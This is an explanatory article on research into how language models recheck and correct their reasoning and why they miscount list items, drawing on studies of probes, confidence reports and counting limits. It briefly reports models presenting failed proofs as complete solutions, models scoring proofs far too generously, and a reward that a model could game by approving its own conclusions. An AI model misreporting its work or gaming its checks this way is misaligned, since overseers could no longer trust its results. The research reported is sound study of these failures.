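SCoRe prompted the model to review its answer. A reasoning model can recheck its work without such a prompt, within a single chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how this behaviour developed without a direct reward.

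DeepSeek started with a model called DeepSeek-V3-Base and had it write 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded a response if its final answer was correct, or if its code passed a set of tests, and also if the reasoning was in the required format. The training then compared each response with the other 15:

relative reward = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

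Leaving aside the reward for format, if four of the 16 responses are right, each right response gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right responses more likely, including any passage in which the model rechecked a step. Rechecking therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses that end correctly, though useless phrases can become more common in the same way.

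The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses also grew much longer. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model stopped while solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. But the steps printed before the interruption are correct, and the model began its second attempt by repeating them, so the example shows it rechecking its work but not correcting an error.

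DeepSeek also counted occurrences of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that these counts are not per token, so longer responses alone could explain part of the rise. The gain in accuracy is much better evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show how much rechecking contributed.

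### The generation-verification gap

SCoRe and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both needed a program that knew the right answers during training. If a model could judge its own answers well enough, it could learn from the ones it accepted, without an answer key. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much there would be to learn. They call this quantity the generation-verification gap:

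gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is the average score. The term f[w(g)] is f's answers weighted by g's verdicts. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones get 0. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the gain from checking that Lu and colleagues measured.

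A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question. If checking raises accuracy on a question from 80% to 89%, the gap is nine points out of a possible 20, and the relative gap is 45%.

"Mind the Gap" (2024) measured how much accuracy improved when models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families selected among their own answers. Each model generated 128 answers to each question and then checked them. The smallest models gained nothing on school mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. With some ways of checking, the gain relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with training computation. When one model checked another's answers, the gain was larger with stronger checkers and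 smaller with stronger answerers, whose mistakes were harder to detect.

On questions of fact, the gap between a model's accuracy on the answers it preferred and its overall accuracy was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that has never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and its accuracy was 17 points higher among the answers it preferred.

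Song and colleagues then trained the models on answers the models had judged correct, and repeated the process. After two or three rounds, the gap on school mathematics was almost zero. The models got more answers right on a single try, but when given many tries at each problem, they solved fewer problems. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had been rejecting correct answers that they rarely produced. A model trained only on its own judgments also learns from the wrong ones, which using an answer key prevents.

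### The self-correction blind spot

A model with a positive gap can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent when asked, but it might still fail to do so while writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the text gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there without correcting it.

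Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to competition problems for which language models had written faulty solutions.

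Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models could evidently correct many of these errors, but usually did not start to without the added word. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the median response contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved at mathematics even though more than 98% of the examples were not mathematical, which suggests that it had learned a general habit rather than new facts.

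The blind spot is partly a result of how the test works. The model responds to an error in the user's message with a new reply, in which it can solve the problem from the beginning, but when the error is in its own reply, that reply may already look finished. Most of the errors in the test were also not the model's own. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps with a small share of natural errors, and the model may lack the knowledge to detect the rest.

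Every item in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon correct work.

### When the final answer is not enough

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but it can't grade a proof that way. Shortly after the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models its six problems, which all require full proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Expert graders awarded Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%. Several of these models did very well in contests that ask only for a number.

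The models often treated a crucial step as obvious or generalized a pattern from a few small cases without proof. They also presented nearly all their failed proofs as complete solutions. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the proofs, the two models gave scores up to 20 times as high as the experts' scores.

These results fit how developers had trained the models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. The scores soon became outdated, since AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer.

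DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Experts gave each training proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The model listed the problems it found and gave a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the experts'.

This left a loophole, because a grader could give a bad proof the right score while citing mistakes that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported mistakes existed, and included its verdict in the grader's reward. That model's average quality rating for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

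A third model then learned to write proofs and to grade its own work. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × grader's score for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

Suppose a proof has a small gap and deserves a score of 0.5. If the model accurately reports the gap, it gets the full score for its self-assessment, and its reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If it gives itself full marks, its self-assessment is off by half a point, and its reward is at most 0.50. A complete proof can still earn the highest reward, so training encourages the model to repair the gap before it finishes.

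The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation to write, grade and revise many proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. The model that wrote a proof was no longer its only judge, because separately trained graders could catch its mistakes. The results therefore reflect the performance of the whole system more than a model's ability to work through a proof once.

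### Practising only the checking

Even if training a model to solve problems does little to improve its checking, training it to check might still improve its solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of training on three Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each model was trained to solve mathematics problems, and another was rewarded only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged in training were right and half were wrong, so it could not score well by always approving them.

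The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, the average length of a solution, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

| Model | Training | Problems solved (%) | Tokens per solution | Solutions judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Solving | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| | Checking | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | Solving | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
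| | Checking | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | Solving | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| | Checking | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to check work solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and wrote shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to check learned when a check was worthwhile and wasted less text on checks that changed nothing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions and had the models continue from there. The model trained to check recovered more often than the one trained to solve.

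Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve self-checking. This held for the two smaller models, but after training only on solving, the largest improved from 64.5% to 68.8% at judging another model's solutions, nearly as much as it did from training on checking. Three small models from one family are too few to show whether the difference between the two kinds of training disappears as models grow. At all three sizes, alternating between the two gave a higher average solving score than training on solving alone, including 40.3% against 38.9% for the largest.

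### Finding the faulty step

A model that knows its answer is wrong still has to find the mistake, which GPT-4 did poorly in 2023. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made this easier by having models write one complete step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what remained.

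The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When they told a model which of its answers were wrong, but not where the mistakes were, this procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. It corrected 34% more wrong answers than the same procedure with unstructured reasoning. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the deletions removed the first mistake, compared with 17% to 67% without separate steps. These figures are estimates because three Claude models decided where the first mistake was. When the remaining text was free of errors, the model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer.

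Without an answer key, the models had to decide for themselves which answers needed work. The procedure then corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% but lower that of a model that starts above about 73%. Samanta and colleagues conclude that judging whether an answer is right remains the main obstacle. Of the models they tested, the two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family judged their own answers most reliably and gained the most.

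### Stated confidence during a calculation

Some agent software asks a model to state its confidence after every step and returns to an earlier step when that confidence falls. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether this works with four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). After each step of a mathematics problem, the model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence in all the work so far.

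The models made 15,200 attempts. Theron kept only the problems that a model solved sometimes but not always, so that its failures were not simply due to a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given a correct solution but not the model's stated confidence, then located the first mistake in each attempt. The resulting set had 2,017 attempts with an error. In a test on 100 faulty solutions from another collection, Opus 5.5 placed the mistake at the right step in 85.

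At the first mistake, the models' average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its mistakes, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of mistakes.

Theron also calculated how often the models gave lower confidence to a step with a mistake in or before it than to a sound step at the same position, counting ties as half. A perfect signal would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561, so their stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. It also seemed not to reflect how the risk of error accumulates. Someone who is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only 77% sure of all five, but the models mostly repeated their confidence in the latest step.

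In a second experiment, Theron stopped solutions just after the first mistake and replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10%. The model then continued each version eight times. Theron did the same after steps in solutions without mistakes. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After a mistake, 95% | After a mistake, 10% | After a correct step, 95% | After a correct step, 10% |
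|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

A low confidence score helped all four models recover from mistakes, even though it didn't identify the error. It also made all four abandon some correct work. When the prompt told the models to re-examine their steps whenever confidence fell below 50%, recovery after a mistake rose to 38.5% for Phi-4 and 32.5% for Llama. But with the same prompt, a low score after a correct step lowered Llama's success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%.

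Whether such doubt is useful therefore depends on how often it appears in the right place:

required share of warnings at real mistakes = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

For Llama without the extra instruction, the harm is 13.0 points and the benefit 10.2, so at least 56% of the warnings have to be at real mistakes to offset the harm. The minimum is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The Phi-4 estimate is the least certain because only 25 problems met the conditions for inclusion. Since the models' own numbers barely distinguish mistakes from correct steps, the warnings would have to come from another source.

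In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli makes the related argument that an agent should not give up every conclusion it judges unjustified, even if its self-assessments are usually right. The process that produced the conclusion may have used information that the self-assessment lacks, and a good overall record doesn't show how reliable self-assessments are when they conflict with the agent's conclusions. A negative self-assessment is still a good reason to check further or delay acting. Rewarding a model when its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve the problem, because the model can get the reward by approving everything it concludes.

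### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

Theron's models seldom noticed a mistake. A model can also judge an answer correctly and then ignore its judgement. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models answers that supposedly came from a tool or another source. For example, a model is told that a calculator gave 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. In separate trials, they tested whether a model could solve the problem, could judge the suggested answer, and would use that answer.

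On logic problems, models used 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. They were also more easily misled by errors they were already likely to make. Kawada and Kellis describe the result with a formula:

final odds = (original odds)ʷ × effect of the suggestion

A model that followed the rules of probability would have w equal to 1, but on arithmetic the measured values were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours 127 over 137 by nine to one, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds of 137 against 127 by six. With w equal to 1, the model still favours 127 by nine to six. With w equal to 0.5, its original preference shrinks to three to one, so it now favours 137 by two to one.

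An agent that asks a second model for advice may gain little if both tend to make the same mistakes. A separate check helps only if its result affects what happens next.

### Does this apply to the largest models?

By late 2026, the largest models had solved major open problems, and the proof checker Lean had verified some of the proofs line by line. The models probably could not have done this if they noticed their mistakes as rarely as Theron's four models did. If each step of an argument has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a 1,000-step argument is sound only about once in 23,000 attempts. These models must have made far fewer errors or corrected most of them.

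A system can generate many attempts, have other models criticise them, and use Lean to reject any proof that fails. It then needs only one success, even if the model was equally confident in all its failures. A proof that passes is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but little evidence of how well the model monitored itself, because the corrections may have come from the other models or from Lean.

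Theron warns that the results may not extend to models with more than 70 billion parameters or to reasoning models. Size made no visible difference within the experiment, since Phi-4 has about twice as many parameters as the others and its stated confidence was exactly at chance. Training is a better reason to expect a difference, because none of the four was a reasoning model and Tsui found that reasoning models usually corrected errors placed in their own text. Opus 5.5 was also good at locating the small models' mistakes, but it was checking other models' work and had a correct solution to compare it with.

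A stated percentage may also be a poor measure of what a model detects. A reasoning model can write "wait" and fix a step without reporting low confidence, and a model's internal numbers may contain signs of an error that it doesn't put into words. Theron did not test either possibility. Repeating the experiment on the leading models would require harder problems that they solve only some of the time, and permission to edit their replies partway through, which most developers don't give to outsiders.

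The existing evidence suggests that training can make the largest models recheck their work and recover from more of their mistakes, but that a high stated confidence is not evidence that a particular step is right. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In Theron's experiment, 231 of the 2,017 attempts with a mistake still ended in the right answer, and all 231 would have counted as successes under a reward based only on final answers.

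## 2025 to 2026: what happens inside a model that miscounts

The theories about tokens and averages attribute miscounting to the form in which text reaches a model, or to the way attention combines it. They don't show whether a model that writes a wrong number had the right one earlier in its calculation. Since 2025, researchers have looked for the right number in the residual stream, and for short lists they have usually found it.

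### How Claude tracks the length of a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a kind of counting that models do well. Many texts, such as emails and source code, have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict where each line ends. The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this even though it receives tokens, not characters. In one text, the lines held up to 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters, including its space and full stop, which was too many to fit. Haiku correctly predicted a line break, with a probability of 79%.

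A probe estimates such a count from the numbers in one token's residual stream:

estimated count = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each h is one of those numbers. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every text. To find them, researchers run the model on texts whose true counts they know and choose the values that give the smallest squared errors. The usual measure of success is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average count)

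A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. A probe scored 0.985 on Haiku's numbers after an early layer. If the counts ran evenly from 1 to 150, that score would still leave a typical error of about five characters.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream for every count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. So the good fit doesn't mean that Haiku stores the count along a straight line, with an equal step for each extra character. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to sit very close together or stretch to very large values. A curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing such large values.

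A probe also can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the residual stream that contains the curve. Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the values that represent a count of 42 characters with the average values for other counts, and this changed whether Haiku broke the line. These experiments are much stronger evidence that Haiku uses the curve than the probe's score is. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand the task without looking at the model's individual features, and made little progress because they were training probes for quantities that Haiku does not store cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

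Haiku estimates how many characters have passed since the last line break. Several attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, together multiply the number of tokens since that break by about four, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Inserting "@@", a marker common in records of software changes, made some of these heads attend less to the line break and disrupted the prediction, even though it didn't make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs mostly came from code.

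*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping test to open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it breaks lines.

### Seven models and 1,300 lists

In September 2026, Ait Hou and colleagues reported a study of counting errors in seven open models. Each model counted the items in the same 1,300 lists. The lists had 3 to 15 items, with 20 lists for each combination of length and item type. The five types were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. The researchers prompted each model for a single number.

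The table gives percentages, except in the fourth column, which shows accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points. The fifth column covers wrong answers on common words.

| Model | Right, common words | Right, random strings | Even minus odd lengths | Wrong answers that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58 | 77 | +36 | 75 |
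| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 | 92 | +40 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86 | 93 | +10 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45 | 70 | +39 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38 | 46 | +24 | 94 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 45 | +5 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 54 | −24 | 99 |

Qwen 2.5 32B's bias toward even numbers continued beyond eleven items. With common words, its accuracy was 75% for twelve items, 25% for thirteen, 85% for fourteen and 0% for fifteen. It tended to answer 12 for eleven items and 14 for fifteen. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, had almost the same accuracy gap between even and odd lengths. OLMo's wrong answers clustered around a few mid-range numbers, especially 11.

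These patterns differ between models in the same family. The smaller Gemma 2 9B gave the same mid-range number for most long lists, so it did better on some odd lengths than on even ones. Each model's mistakes were distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers correctly identified which of the seven models had produced them 93% of the time.

All seven models did better on the random strings than on the common words, even though the random strings took up far more tokens. In Qwen's tokenizer, eleven random strings came to 49 tokens and eleven common words to 11. This is evidence against the number of tokens as the cause of miscounting.

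Another test of whether models count words instead of items used lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york". A model that counted words would answer one too many. For lists with an even number of items, Qwen 2.5 32B gave the number of items about 65% to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. The results for odd lengths don't show which it counted. With eleven items, Qwen answered 12 in 85% of cases, but 12 is both the number of words and its usual wrong answer for eleven ordinary items.

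The averaging theory doesn't fit these results well either. It predicts that accuracy falls steadily as lists grow, but Qwen's accuracy rises and falls from one length to the next. Ait Hou and colleagues also could not trace the favoured numbers to the training text, which is where the next-word account suggests they come from. A number's frequency in a sample of 50,000 of OLMo's training documents did not predict accuracy on lists of eight or more items. Later training does have an effect. Training Qwen 2.5 32B to follow instructions widened its gap between even and odd lengths on common words from 47 points to 77.

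### The true count behind a wrong answer

Ait Hou and colleagues then trained a probe for each model to estimate the count from the residual stream at the point where the model gives its answer, using 520 lists of common words. When a model's answer was wrong, its probe's estimate, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. On lists of fifteen items, Qwen 2.5 32B was never right, while its probe was right 93% of the time.

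A residual stream contains thousands of numbers, so a probe could find a pattern that fits 520 lists by chance. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore tested each probe only on lists left out of its training. They also trained new probes after shuffling the true counts among the lists, and these were right only about 7% of the time, roughly what guessing among 13 lengths would give. Always guessing the most common true count among the lists a model miscounted would have been right 11% to 26% of the time.

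They also trained probes to predict the number the model wrote. When the model's answer was wrong, these probes were right only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to read than the model's own answer. This supports the idea that the count survives, but also shows that a weighted sum of these numbers can miss information the model uses to write its answer.

The probes worked only within the range of lengths they were trained on. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items estimated about ten for every list of 11 to 15, and was never right. When the training lists ran from 3 to 15 items but left out one length from 11 to 14, the probe was right more than 70% of the time on the missing length. A curve like the one in Haiku might explain this, since a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve can be far off beyond that stretch.

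None of these checks separates the number of items from the length of the prompt. In Qwen's tokenizer, each common word in the examples is a single token, so a list with one more item is also one token longer. A probe could succeed by reading the position of the last token, which the model might encode without using it to answer the question.

To find where the answer goes wrong, Ait Hou and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to the numbers from earlier layers. In Qwen and Gemma, the correct second digit often scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers but lower in the late layers. They suspected that this switch came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. Multiplying the output of one late block by −0.5 corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on the odd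 lengths and 25% of Qwen 2.5 14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma's. An earlier trial on eight Gemma errors had suggested a figure near 69%. The change also made 182 of Qwen 2.5 32B's correct answers wrong while fixing 84 errors, so it didn't work as a repair.

Having the model write out the items before giving the total worked far better. Accuracy on lists of 10 to 15 items rose to 97–100% in the three models Ait Hou and colleagues tested this way. Rewording the question didn't help. The preference for even numbers also remained when the models had to state how many arguments they would pass to a software tool.

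### From a count to a digit

If the correct count is inside the model, something must stop the model from writing it. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) looked for the obstacle in the output step, where the model scores every token it can write. Each token has a list of numbers, called a row. The model multiplies the row by the final residual stream, number by number, and adds up the results to get the token's score. If the residual stream changes in a direction at right angles to the row for "7", the score for "7" doesn't change.

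Garcia gave Qwen3-8B short passages and asked, for example, how many cats they mentioned. The passages also mentioned other animals, and their length varied independently of the count so that it could not be used to predict the answer. Probes read the count with an R² above 0.99, but the direction they read was almost at right angles to the rows for the digits. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Its average size here was at most 0.032 in any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. A similar probe for the token that the model was about to write scored 0.115.

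Garcia suggests that training causes this, because most digits in ordinary text appear in places such as dates and numbered lists, and the rows for digits adapt to those uses. Fine-tuning the rows on sums such as "3 + 4 = 7" left the angle almost unchanged and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%. Fine-tuning them on counting nearly quadrupled the cosine and raised accuracy to 51.5%.

The next table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy after several changes, first when it could choose only among the digits 1 to 9 and then when it could write anything.

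| Change | Digits only (%) | Any text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Adapt the attention weights | 96.0 | 83.1 |
| Use the probe's count as the answer | 98.7 | 96.0 |

Retraining the rows helped only when the model had to answer with a digit. When it could write anything, it wrote something else first. Adapting the attention weights worked in both conditions. The 83.1% is the result on a mix of tasks that includes counting letters and adding numbers. On counting objects alone, the result was between 94.5% and 97.0%.

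But the angle can't be the whole explanation. When Garcia asked Qwen3-8B to count things in more natural passages, it was right 88.7% of the time, although the average cosine was still only 0.015. The model therefore failed and succeeded at nearly the same angle. In a single-run comparison, adapting the feed-forward blocks raised accuracy on free answers to 96.0%, while adapting the attention weights raised it to 63.5%, even though adapting the attention weights moved the correct digit much closer to the top of the output ranking. Garcia's results show that the model holds a usable count and that further training can get it into the answer, but they are weaker evidence about what blocks it.

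### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, proposed a more specific obstacle. Venkatesh gave models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how often it appeared. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B always answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. The larger Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly, but missed a single "banana" in the middle of the list.

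In the three models that failed, probes could still recover the right number from the late layers where the wrong answer appeared. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a feed-forward block 85% to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number before this block and 8 after it, for every list length Venkatesh checked from 8 to 15. The block seemed to respond to a row of repeated words, however many there were, but the same model counted ten repeated 1s or 0s correctly.

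Switching the block off changed some of Llama 3.2 1B's answers but never produced a right one. For example, its answer for twelve apples went from 8 to 16. A similar intervention worked better in Llama 3.2 3B. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with its average over lists of different words, the model's answer for eleven apples changed from 14 to 11, but it also answered 11 for ten apples. Separating the apples with commas made the 3B model count correctly without any change to its weights, but did not help the 1B model.

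The block evidently contributes to the error, at least in the 3B model, but little data supports the claim that the correct count was present all along. Each probe used only 13 prompts, one for each number of apples from 3 to 15. Prompts with more apples were always longer, so these probes too could have detected the prompt's length rather than the count.

### A limit on long rows

Dai and Fan tested far longer rows of a single repeated symbol, and half of the models lost count at or before 50 items. The first version of their paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), reported on 126 models. The revised version, retitled *A minimal probe of task modeling*, covers 205. The counting limits in the two versions are not directly comparable, because the first allowed an average error of up to 5% of the row's length, while the revision requires exact answers.

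To find a model's limit, the revised version tests every length in ascending order and looks for the point that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the limit five times in ten models, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and about 7% of the limit. Full scans varied more and could differ from one another by 20% to 30%. From the oldest models to the newest, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a model can take in grew about 80-fold.

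The mistakes can identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude model names that a reseller offered, and all eight had almost the same limit and made the same mistakes. The operator later confirmed that a single kind of model served all eight names.

The first version attributed the limit to a fixed number of internal states, like counting on fingers. Each item would move the model to the next state, and once it ran out of states it would have to guess. Wrong answers did cluster at round numbers such as 500. In Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items, the straight-line signal for the count disappeared where the answers failed.

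In the revised version, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors past its limit, and its last digit stayed right, which would not keep happening if the model were only guessing. It made the same kind of error when it had to write the number in words or with spaces between the digits, so the error did not come from writing out the final number.

Dai and Fan also looked inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Below the limit, probes in early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and probes in the last layer were 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate. Past the limit, no probe gave the exact count. The estimate from the earliest layer still rose with the true count, but at only 30% to 50% of its previous rate in five models and 6% in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the count rose.

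Reasoning typically left the limit unchanged, despite using a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some of the reasoning models had run out of space to write, but giving them four times as much space raised the median change only from zero to one item. Among the six open models, reasoning raised the limit by 64% in one and 113% in another, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it by 40% in one that recounted in groups until it ran out of space.

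It is unclear whether the limit matters beyond counting. Dai and Fan found that, across 24 models, those with higher limits could also complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an evaluation group, even after controlling for general ability (a correlation of 0.74). But they found this relation by screening 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance result more likely. Adding the counting limit to a general ability score did not significantly improve predictions of task length.

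### Short lists and long rows

These accounts mostly concern different lengths, so they conflict less than they seem to. The studies that find an accurate count inside a model that answers wrongly mostly looked at counts of up to 15, although Garcia also tested counts of up to 20. Dai and Fan find that the exact count becomes unreadable only past a model's limit, and the median limit is 50. A model could therefore form an accurate count of a short list but lose it before the output, and fail to form an accurate count of a long row.

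Researchers still disagree about what the probes on short lists have found. Most of these probes read the residual stream at the end of the prompt. When Dai and Fan changed the count that the probe could read there, the answer almost never changed, even for rows that the models had counted correctly, so the models were not using that number, at least in that form. Changing the count at every item, about halfway through the layers, did change the answer in three of the six models.

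In another test, Dai and Fan copied a model's internal numbers for the last eight to twelve items of one row into another row, leaving the text unchanged. In 26 of 51 cases across three models, the model continued counting from exactly the first row's total. So the internal numbers for the items contain a count that these models use, and reading a number at the end of the prompt is not enough to identify that count.

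Dai and Fan also separated the count from the length of the prompt by mixing the target symbol with others. The models represented count and length in nearly independent directions, so probes can detect more than length. But the models answered only 10% to 48% of these mixed prompts correctly, at counts far below their limits for identical symbols, and the probes gave the exact count more often than the model itself for only three of the six models. It is therefore doubtful that the models encode the exact count most of the time when they answer wrongly and length doesn't reveal it.

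Only the developers of the leading closed models can repeat these experiments on them, because the experiments require access to a model's internal numbers. Dai and Fan could measure Claude Fable 5's limit from its answers, but those answers don't show whether it loses an accurate count late, as the small models seem to, or never forms one.

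## 2026: how often current models get simple questions right every time

Researchers can count a closed model's mistakes without access to its internal numbers. On 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google test that includes the picture of coffee mugs. It has 544 short questions, 316 of them with a picture. People typically took about a minute per question. A model's main score depends on getting the questions right every time.

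### Choosing the questions

The questions form 136 families, each with a seed and three variants. Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts in which leading models made silly mistakes, identified the basic skills involved, and wrote new seeds for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and answerable without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini 3.1) also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Each variant had to be one that at least one model got wrong, on a panel that had grown to seven.

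Four people then answered each seed with only a notepad to help them. Kelly and colleagues dropped a family if fewer than three of the four were right, which left 251 of the 315 families. They removed another 115 after checking for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

The variants change the task as well as the wording. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. Its variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. A model that gets only some of these right is inconsistent across similar tasks, but it has not given different answers to the same question.

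### Sixteen right answers

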